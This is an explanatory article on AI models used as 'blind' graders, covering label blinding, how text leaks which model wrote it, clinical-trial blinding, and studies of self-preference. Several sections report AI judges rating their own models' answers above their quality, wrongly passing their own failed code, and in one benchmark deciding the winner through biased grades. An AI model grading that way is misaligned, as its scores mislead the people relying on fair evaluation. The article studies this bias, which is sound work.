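# Blind grading by AI when the text reveals what was hidden

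## What does it mean for an automated grader to be blind?

An AI grader, or judge, is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies texts. Teachers use such graders on essays and exam answers, employers use them on résumés, and AI researchers use them to compare language models, because much of what those models produce has no answer key. The people who run a grader often call it blind, meaning that they have hidden something from it that should not affect the grade, such as the writer's name. The practice and the word both come from medicine, where the doctor who judges whether a patient has recovered ideally does not know which treatment the patient received. But "blind" covers several claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

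### How an AI grader works

Whoever runs the grader sends the model a prompt containing an instruction, the text and usually a rubric (a written list of what earns marks). The model returns a score or a verdict. The instruction can be very short. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three leading models to rate the writing in a document from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and to return only the number. A rubric usually splits the work into smaller questions. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental-health conversations, the grader judges each criterion in a separate call and answers only whether the response meets it.

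In pointwise grading, the model scores one text on its own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a paper on marking students' mathematics, contrasts this with pairwise grading, where the model compares two texts and picks the better one. Researchers often use pairwise grading to find out which of two models people would prefer, while pointwise grading suits cases where somebody needs a mark.

The order of items in a prompt can change the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models favour score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, and that reordering the criteria changes the scores when one prompt covers several of them. Researchers therefore shuffle the order, and a few random orders were enough to reduce the error for most of the models in that study. Shuffling the texts also helps hide who wrote them, because if all of one model's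 answers come first in a batch, their position identifies their source.

### Hidden attributes and how people hide them

The hidden attribute is whatever the grader is not supposed to know or use. Often it is the model that wrote the text. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service, and three AI graders scored the 1,602 resulting runs without seeing the models' names. The hidden attribute can also be the writer's group. For example, a history student who learned English late should get the same mark as a native speaker who makes the same argument. In experiments it is the condition, meaning the version of the experiment that produced the text. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave chatbots the same everyday request with and without access to a user's sensitive history, and the grader was not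 supposed to know which set-up produced each reply.

The usual remedy is label blinding, which removes explicit statements of the hidden attribute from what the grader sees. For an experiment with AI software developers, *Everything but the Software* (2026) describes assigning random packet identifiers, shuffling the submission order, and removing run IDs, treatment notes and usage logs. In *SGHA* (2026), which compares methods for finding research problems, five graders received packets in one common format, and the researchers used the key linking packets to methods only after scoring. *HexEval* (2026), a system for assessing scholars by their papers, removes more from the text itself. It uses fixed rules to strip out names, affiliations, acknowledgments and funding, then a language model to remove leftover mentions of institutions and projects.

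Popov's experiment gives a good reason to code the file names as well. The four documents were Popov's own, written without AI help, and only the file name changed. It was either neutral or included "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Over 10,944 calls, all three models scored identical documents differently under different names. A typical shift was 0.1 to 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, and the largest gap within one document was 0.85. The sizes may not carry over to other set-ups. Popov had to put the file name into the prompt, because the service connecting to the models dropped the names of uploaded files, and a small follow-up with real uploads produced different shifts.

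### Three claims that "blind" runs together

A researcher who reports that a grader was blind could mean any of the following.

1. **The label is absent.** Nothing in the prompt states the hidden attribute.
2. **The attribute cannot be inferred.** Nobody could guess it from the text better than chance. How well some guesser actually does is the attribute's recoverability.
3. **The score does not depend on the attribute.** Texts of equal quality get equal scores whichever model, group or condition they came from. The name for this is score invariance. In symbols, with S for the score, Q for quality and A for the attribute, it requires at least that E[S | Q, A] = E[S | Q]: once quality is fixed, knowing the attribute does not change the expected score.

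Anyone can check for labels by reading the prompt, but it takes experiments to show that the grader can't infer the hidden information or that its scores don't depend on it. Researchers who have only removed the labels sometimes write as if they had run those experiments.

A reader can still work out a hidden label from information left in the text. This information is called leakage, and it is common in academic peer review, which often hides authors' names from reviewers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B only a paper's title and abstract and five candidate authors, all active in the paper's field. The model ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11% on the same kind of task, which is oddly below chance, so chance is the fairer comparison. Qwen2.5-72B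 is also an old model by the standards of late 2026.

Leakage can be much more obvious than this. The HUSH-Bench grader's prompt, which Xu and colleagues call "condition-blind", had no condition label, but they note that "content can still reveal condition". Suppose a user asks for a quiet weekend plan and the reply brings up the user's support group, which the request never mentioned. A reader can tell at once that the chatbot had access to the history.

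A score can also be unaffected by an attribute that is obvious in the text. If a grader only compares the final number in a mathematics answer with the key, its marks will be the same even if every answer opens with the name of the model that wrote it. Language models sometimes come close to this on average. In Popov's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol gave documents "from Chen" and documents "from Sergey" mean scores that differed by 0.001. But Sol scored the "Chen" version 0.07 higher on one document and 0.08 lower on another, and the corresponding figures for Gemini 4 Argon were 0.24 higher and 0.35 lower. A candidate gets one mark for one document, so a small average difference doesn't protect someone whose own document is scored lower under their name.

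The case that people most often overlook is a score that depends on the attribute although the grader never identifies anyone. Imagine a grader of physics answers that takes off half a point when a writer leaves out "a" and "the". Native speakers of Russian, which has no articles, do this more often than native speakers of English. The grader forms no view about anybody's first language, and if someone asked it to guess, it might do badly. The Russian speakers still get lower marks for the same physics. (In an English composition exam the missing articles would be a fault that the rubric counts, so whether there is any bias here depends on what the marks are for.)

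Even a weak trace of the hidden group can shift grades. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of texts from group A and 45% of texts from group B, the groups are equally large, and the grader takes off a full point for it. Someone guessing the group from the phrase alone would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Group A still loses a tenth of a point more than group B on average, and grading more texts makes that gap more certain to appear.

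If a text carried no trace of the hidden attribute, so that nobody could infer it, a score computed from that text could not depend on it. In practice, researchers can show only that a particular guesser failed to infer the attribute, and a grader may still respond to cues that the guesser missed or could not name. Neutral labels offer even less assurance, because two of Popov's three graders still favoured text from their own model family when the file names were neutral.

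### Why anyone blinds an assessor

Blinding in clinical trials helps keep expectations from biasing the results. An assessor who hopes a new treatment works and knows who received it may judge a borderline wound to be healed. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, note that no analytical technique reliably corrects for such bias afterwards, so trialists try to prevent it.

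Medical researchers also disagree about what "blinding" means. Monaghan and colleagues define it as withholding information, which corresponds to an absent label. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a lack of awareness, so an assessor who has correctly worked out the treatment is no longer blind by that definition. Monaghan and colleagues report that when researchers asked trial authors what they meant by "double-blind", the answers contained 15 different operational meanings. The 2010 edition of the main reporting guideline for trials told authors to abandon the term and state who was unaware of what.

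The cleanest evidence of how much harm an unblinded assessor does comes from trials in which one assessor knew the treatment, another did not, and both judged the same outcome. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgments and mostly subjective, such as whether an ulcer had healed. For each trial, the paper divided the odds ratio for treatment failure based on the unblinded assessor's judgments by the one based on the blinded assessor's. The odds ratio is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a result below 1 means that the unblinded assessor saw more benefit from the treatment.

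The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. At that rate, if blinded assessments gave a treatment an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessments would give it 0.51.

Misclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial was enough to produce this bias. In the trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients, but only 18% fewer among controls. This is differential error, meaning error whose frequency or direction differs between groups. It matters for AI grading because people often vouch for a grader by reporting how often it agrees with human markers, and a grader with a respectable agreement rate can still be biased enough to change a study's conclusion.

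Moustgaard and colleagues, with Hróbjartsson as senior author, later found no such effect. They compared blinded trials with unblinded trials on the same question, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes judged by observers, the ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. They had not expected this, and suggested that blinding may matter less than people think, that the estimates may be too imprecise, or that the method may be at fault. Unblinded trials also differ from blinded ones in other ways, and mistakes about which trials were blinded would pull the ratio towards 1.

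The 2012 comparison seems the better guide for AI graders because two assessors looked at the same patients with different information. That is very close to showing a grader the same text with and without a label. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review of such studies, likewise rates the certainty of comparisons within trials as moderate and of those between trials as low. But 36% is a poor forecast for any particular case, since the ratios in the 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average ratio as a correction factor, and Moustgaard and colleagues recommend continuing to blind trials where possible.

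### When the evidence is in the thing to be judged

Trialists can often hide the revealing evidence from the assessor. *Study protocol for VIdeo assisted thoracoscopic lobectomy versus conventional Open LobEcTomy* describes a British trial comparing keyhole and open lung surgery. The operating team puts large dressings on every patient, covering both the real incisions and the places where the other operation would have left them, so the nurse who collects the follow-up data sees the same dressings on everyone. In *Sutures versus staples for wound closure in orthopaedic surgery*, patients wear long sleeves or trousers when they meet the assessor.

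Monaghan and colleagues require a device for blinding an assessor to conceal the relevant information without interfering with an accurate assessment. A dressing, for example, meets both conditions when the assessor can judge accurately without seeing what it covers.

Sometimes an assessor cannot be kept blind because the evidence they must examine reveals the treatment. *Prospective randomised controlled trial of Algisite™ M, Cuticerin™, and Sorbact®* compared three dressings for wounds left where surgeons had taken skin for a graft. Surgeons scored healing from photographs. Two of the dressings left an imprint of their weave in the healing skin and the third was hard to remove completely, so the surgeons occasionally recognised an imprint or a remnant. Covering the wound would have hidden these marks, but also the healing the surgeons had to score. Hróbjartsson and colleagues met the same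 problem in their review and excluded trials whose blinded assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because X-rays showed the ceramic material used in the experimental treatment.

Like those surgeons, a grader of texts nearly always has to see material that can reveal what was hidden. HexEval keeps the methods, results and limitations in each anonymised paper because a grader needs them to judge the work. It warns that method names, datasets and writing style may still identify the author.

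## How much does a text reveal about the model that wrote it?

A fairly simple program can usually identify which of several language models wrote an ordinary answer, even when the model's name has been removed. To test this, researchers send the same prompts to several models and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on most of the labelled answers and test it on the rest. Its accuracy measures how well that classifier can identify the author among those particular models. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two candidate models and 12.5% with eight, so an accuracy figure means little without the number of candidates.

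### Where the traces are

Sometimes a model's name appears in the text it wrote. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) discusses a system in which several models analyse political statements and the prompts hide the models' identities. Text from Gemini models could still include the fact that Google had trained them, and GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated". Anyone who notices a name or stock phrase can delete it, but other traces run through the whole text.

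Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, looked for these traces in answers from five 2024 chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each, and it identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. They then removed information from the text to see what the classifier's accuracy depended on.

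Layout alone was enough to identify the model 73.1% of the time when Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only the bold type, italics, headings, lists and code blocks. Claude, for example, often wrote without bold type or headings, which the other models used more. When the researchers told four small open models to avoid formatting, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Limiting responses to 100 words instead lowered it from 96.3% to 93.0%.

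Word choice reveals more about which model wrote a text than layout does. Sun and colleagues stripped out punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer into random order, and a classifier still identified the model with 88.9% accuracy. Shuffling the letters as well cut accuracy to 39.1%. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the" and "and" much less than the other models did.

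Models also differ in grammar. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, counted how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech occur in machine-written texts. The proportions differed between model families but were similar across Llama models of very different sizes. McGovern and colleagues call such a set of small frequency differences a model's fingerprint.

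A model can be identified partly by what it writes about and in how much detail. Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers, then trained new classifiers to identify the original model from the rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after each answer was summarized in one paragraph. A paraphrase changes the wording but can keep the same points, order and level of detail.

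### Removing the cues one at a time

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, repeated this kind of test on newer models and removed the cues cumulatively. They took one model from each of eight families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT) and collected answers to 799 mostly open-ended prompts. Their main classifier was logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. They put all the answers to a prompt in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier never trained on other answers to a test prompt.

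The features came in four groups:

- **Layout and length:** counts of words, paragraphs, headings, list items and punctuation marks, and how often phrases repeat.
- **Grammar:** sequences of parts of speech, together with statistics such as the variety of the vocabulary.
- **Words:** the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.
- **Embedding:** 1,536 numbers that another model computes to represent the meaning of the text.

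The researchers started by removing the first and last 15 words of each answer (fewer if the answer was short), because models often open and close in set ways. They then removed the formatting, followed by capital letters, punctuation, symbols and emojis. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every answer in full and applied the same removals to the paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of answers the classifier attributed correctly, where chance is 12.5%.

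| Version of the text | Layout and length | Grammar | Words | Embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answer | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Opening and closing words cut | 48.8 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9 | 56.3 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
| Case and punctuation also removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Full paraphrase only | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
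| Full paraphrase, then all removals | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

Few people would want to grade essays as lowercase paraphrases with no punctuation or formatting, but even from this last version, the classifier picked the right model more than four times as often as chance.

Layout cues were the easiest to destroy, and words remained the most informative single group throughout. Accuracy in the embedding column fell when the researchers removed formatting and punctuation, so embeddings evidently reflect style as well as meaning. The 41.9% in the last row therefore doesn't measure content alone.

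Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more here than in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, where accuracy stayed above 90%. This is probably partly because Modarres and colleagues had eight candidate models instead of five and only about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000. A classifier trained on more examples might well beat 56%. But their classifier only had to choose among eight known models, which is easier than naming the source of a text that could have come from anywhere.

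### Where the fingerprint is faint

Related models are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the classifier's accuracy on raw text ranged from 61% (the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1) to 72% (the 70-billion-parameter version and Llama 4 Maverick), where chance is 50%. But models from the same family do not always write alike. The classifier was 94% accurate at distinguishing two versions of Mistral Small and 83% accurate at distinguishing Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.

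Short texts also reveal less. Given only 50 words of a fully stripped paraphrase, the classifier identified the right one of eight models about 22% of the time if the words came from the beginning or middle of the answer, and 27% if they came from the end. Given the whole paraphrase, it was right about 50% of the time.

The task matters at least as much. When Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on new prompts, it was right for 95% of the pieces of argument or advice and 88% of the creative writing, but only 36% of the rewritten passages and 39% of the texts that combined supplied notes. In those last two tasks, the supplied text determines most of the content, so models have less room to differ.

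The averages hide large differences between models. On the note-combining task, the classifier recognised all 40 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 6 of the 40 by GPT-4.1. These figures don't show how often it wrongly attributed other models' answers to Claude. If models competed on such a task, removing their names could conceal some of them and leave others easy to identify.

Seeing several answers to one question also makes the author easier to identify. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted this average from each one, which removes what the answers share. Accuracy at identifying the model from embeddings then rose from 26% to 53% on the note-combining task. Only a grader that sees several answers together has the information needed for a similar comparison.

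### How fingerprints arise

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, so models trained on different collections write differently. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) could identify with 85.0% accuracy which of six public models had written a text, where chance is 16.7%. These models had gone through only this first stage of training. Some of the giveaways looked like leftovers from cleaning the data. For instance, the Japanese model Sarashina2 tended to produce "XXXX", which often masks an e-mail address or telephone number.

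Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models on identical data, and the differences shrank but did not disappear. Accuracy at identifying which of three models wrote a text, where chance is 33.3%, was 55.6% when the models differed in size. When the models were the same size and differed only in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, accuracy was 49.4%. It was 46.1% when they differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data, and still 39.9% when only the starting values differed.

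These smaller effects faded as training went on, and they are slight compared with the gap between models trained on different data. But they suggest that developers can't remove fingerprints entirely just by agreeing on a common dataset.

Companies then train a model further to behave as an assistant, and this seems to make its text easier to identify. Sun and colleagues could tell four open models apart 87.3% of the time before that training and 96.3% after it, although the prompts differed between the two tests.

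Later training can also pass one model's style to another, so a text may have the style of a model that did not write it. Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained two copies of one model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

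### Can graders recognise the author?

The classifiers learned from labelled examples, often thousands of them. A grader normally gets none, so the classifiers' success does not show that a grader could do the same.

The early evidence was mixed. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Given one summary at a time, it did worse and nearly always said it hadn't written the summary, even when it had. After training on examples from 500 articles, the weaker GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy on pairs, so the summaries contained signs of their origin that models could learn. Another group, using different prompts, found no consistent self-recognition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language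 Models* (2026) summarises that group's result as models picking the answer they judged best, regardless of its origin.

The clearest negative result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which of the ten had written each text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, where chance is 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The written reasoning of several models showed that they guessed this way because they associated good writing with a few famous model families. GPT-5 was also hampered by a lack of information about itself, and once dismissed "gpt-5" as a made-up name on the grounds that the model had not been released.

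Tests from 2026 had different results. Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four model families had written an analysis of a political statement. Claude was right 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% with 40 labelled ones, compared with 25% by chance. Llama-3.3-70B stayed near chance without examples and reached only 39% with them. Claude identified 97% of Gemini's texts but 79% of its own, so its success did not come from special insight into itself.

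In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) went further by asking models to name the company whose model wrote a text, without examples or a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% from the other eight companies. They usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude, perhaps because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output. That explanation would fit the inherited styles that Sun and colleagues produced on purpose.

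The contrast with Bai and colleagues could have several explanations. Desai and colleagues scored the company rather than the exact model, and they told the model to list its evidence before answering. Models have also become much better at this kind of work. On a related task, judging whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's prose and its ideas, GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 91% of the time. Anyone using a leading model as a grader in late 2026 should assume that it can recognise the big three companies' models in open-ended writing.

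A model can also react to its own text without being asked who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts and measured how confidently each model predicted what came next. Every model was most confident on its own answers. The paper also tested two of the models as they were before assistant training, and neither showed the effect. Very small chat models did not show it either, and it grew with model size. When asked, models could also report that someone else had written part of their reply, but this relied on a different internal mechanism.

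A model can identify text as its own even when its ordinary assistant mode did not produce it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B, G. (2026) found that the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and near zero for human writing. But the probability was about as high for some summaries that its ordinary assistant mode had not produced.

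### Information in the text and information in the grade

In most of these experiments the researchers asked who wrote the text. A grader is given a rubric instead, and it may be able to identify the author without this affecting its score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes such a case. AI judges rated selections made by various models, and statistical analysis could detect which model had made them. Yet the judges did not significantly favour their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's severity. The statistical signature may have been too weak for the judges to recognise.

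A grader may also respond to a text's familiar style without identifying its author, like the imaginary physics grader that penalised missing articles. The signal that G. and Lindsey measured could work this way, though they did not test whether it changes grades. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and showing the authors' names slightly reduced this bias. If the judges had favoured their own answers only because they recognised them, showing the names should have increased the bias.

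## Does hiding the model's name stop a grader from favouring its own answers?

Hiding the model's name mostly doesn't stop a grader from favouring its own answers. Graders that can't see who wrote the answers still tend to rank their own model's answers higher than other graders do. Researchers call it self-preference when a grader rates its own model's output higher than the output's quality warrants. A model that writes the best answer should rank it first, so researchers can't measure self-preference just by counting how often a grader picks its own answer.

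### Eight models grade one another's medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the study of medical answers by Zara Ansari, Shlok Natarajan and colleagues at Stanford University, used 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform. Eight models answered each question, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

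The same eight models then acted as judges. For every question, each judge saw all eight answers together, without names and in a random order. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst without ties. The prompt included an instruction not to try to identify the authors.

The study's main measure compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer. Each answer gets eight ranks, one from the model that wrote it and seven from outside judges, and rank 1 is the best. The rank bias D is:

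D = (average rank from the seven outside judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer)

Suppose the outside judges rank an answer 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 8th, which averages 5, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd. Then D is 5 − 2 = 3, so the model placed its own answer three positions higher than the outside judges did on average. If it had ranked the answer 5th, D would be 0. A model doesn't get a high D just for writing well, because the outside judges give good answers good ranks too.

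With the names hidden, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). In the table, "rivals beaten" is the share of competing answers that a judge ranked below its own.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers (all judges) | Rank bias | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
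| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

These figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the outside judges ranked them about 4.7. The Qwen models ranked most rivals above themselves, but they still ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, so counting only wins would miss their bias. Claude Opus 5 may be more biased than its 0.97 suggests, because outside judges already ranked its answers about second on average. It ranked them first almost every time, so it had hardly any room to show more bias.

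Rubric scores would have given a different result. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a 0-to-5 scale, yet it ranked them above nearly all their rivals. This is probably because Terra marks all answers severely, which lowers the scores it gives but can't affect its rankings.

The bias was about the same (1.26) when the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without a rubric, and correcting for the order of the answers made no difference. In 200 simulated consultations, where another model played the patient, the bias was smaller, ranging from 0.53 to 0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

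To test the effect of hiding the names, the researchers put the true model name on every answer to 200 of the questions and had all eight judges rank them again. The bias was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names showing, a difference of 0.094 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148). They ran each condition only once, so the direction of such a small difference deserves little weight. It is much clearer that hiding the names left almost all of the bias in place.

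### Removing more than the name

In K-Bench, the test of nine models on scientific requests, Brueckner and colleagues gave each run's folder a coded identifier and deleted model and company names from the text the models had written. They also withheld each run's cost per unit of text, because prices differ between companies and would reveal the company. The judges could still read the final answer, open the files and see a summary of every step. The researchers expected traces of writing style to remain, so they also measured self-preference.

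Three models judged every run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were also contestants, while Qwen3.8-Max only judged. For each contestant judge, the researchers calculated:

self-preference = (its score for itself − its average score for the others) − (its peers' score for it − its peers' average score for the others)

GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 out of 10 and the other models 5.06 on average, a gap of 2.84. Its peers gave it 8.10 and the others 6.09, a gap of 2.01. Subtracting the peers' gap from Sol's gives a self-preference of +0.83. The subtraction is meant to remove any real advantage in the quality of Sol's answers, and using gaps removes differences in how harshly each judge grades overall. The same calculation gives Grok +0.11, but one of Grok's two peers is Sol, so that figure depends partly on a judge that may be biased itself.

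Sol gave itself a slightly lower score than its peers gave it. The +0.83 arises because Sol graded almost all the other models far more harshly. Brueckner and colleagues think the true figure may be higher, since Sol couldn't mark the weakest models down much further.

Sol's own grades decided which model came first. Averaged over all three judges, Sol led with 8.04 and Claude Opus 5 followed with 7.61. But Sol gave itself 7.90 and Opus only 6.40, while Qwen3.8-Max gave Opus 8.29 and Sol 8.20, and Grok gave Opus 8.15 and Sol 8.01. Without Sol's grades, Opus would have won by about a tenth of a point. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of the nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth.

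### Is it bias or disagreement?

A judge may rank its own answer higher than its peers do because the answer is right. Suppose a treatment guideline changed last year and only one of eight models has learned the new version. That model writes the up-to-date answer, ranks it first and gets a large positive D, even though the other seven models are the ones that are wrong.

Neither study can rule this out. No human scored any K-Bench run, so Sol may have marked Opus down for errors that the other judges missed. The three judges disagreed most about scientific accuracy, where a judge has to rely on its own knowledge. In the medical study, physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. When the eight judges disagreed, they can't all have been right, but nobody can yet say how much of the 1.22 positions is error.

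Comparing judges also misses any bias they all share. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better. If that is a bias towards long answers and every judge has it equally, it improves the rank that outside judges give a long answer and the rank its author gives it by the same amount, so D stays the same. A panel could therefore show no self-preference by this measure and still reward padding.

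Sometimes an apparent self-preference disappears once researchers adjust for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a common list, and all ten rated the sets on a seven-point scale. Seven rated their own sets higher on average. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 1.09 points more than other models' sets, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's among the best. After researchers adjusted for quality and the judges' severity, and excluded two judges that gave most sets one of two marks, the average self-preference was only 0.003 points.

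Human votes are an alternative standard, but they can also mislead. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The paper takes the difference, 0.52, as the size of GPT-4's bias.

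However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and a fair judge could produce a similar gap if voters make mistakes. If GPT-4's answer were really better in 97% of pairs and voters got one pair in ten wrong, they would vote against GPT-4 in about 12% of pairs, as they actually did, and 78% of those votes would be mistakes. A judge that was always right would agree with only the other 22%. The real error rates are unknown, so the 0.52 may be mostly bias or mostly noise in the votes.

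### Checking judges against an answer key

An answer key solves much of this problem, because researchers can count a judge's mistakes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer program can check. Some came from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as "no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, where a program written by a model passes or fails a test. Twelve models produced outputs and then judged whether each output met each criterion.

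The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. They divided a judge's error rate on its own failures by its average error rate on the failures of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of those from other families, the ratio is 1.5.

Objective criteria did not remove the bias. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. Two of the twelve judges had ratios slightly below 1. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve were above 1, but mostly by small amounts that could be due to chance.

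GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and a judge that rarely makes mistakes about other models can have a very high ratio after relatively few mistakes about itself. Still, those mistakes all favour GPT-5, and a high overall accuracy would hide them.

A strong model's failures might also be harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the LiveCodeBench outputs by how often the twelve judges got them wrong. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups that contained more than a few of its outputs. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest of those groups, so difficulty explains some judges' apparent bias better than others'.

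Asking narrower questions helps somewhat. On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two outputs than when they checked criteria one output at a time. A majority vote of five judges from different model families also cut the ratio for GPT-5's LiveCodeBench outputs from 20.15 to 4.18. Making the judges reason for longer did not reduce the bias.

### Why would a grader favour its own answers?

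A grader might recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own outputs and 0.72 when they didn't.

The judge's rating of a program could instead be influencing its guess about who wrote it, which would weaken that evidence. A judge that wrongly rates a program as correct may be more likely to identify it as its own. In earlier tests, models tended to attribute good writing to famous model families, so a model's guess about authorship can depend on how it rates the quality.

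A judge might instead favour text that seems familiar, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns each next word a high probability. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka and colleagues compared pairs that contained a judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of six judges favoured their own answers no more than other models' answers. The six were weak models even in 2024, and the study had no perplexity values for GPT-4, whose bias had been the largest.

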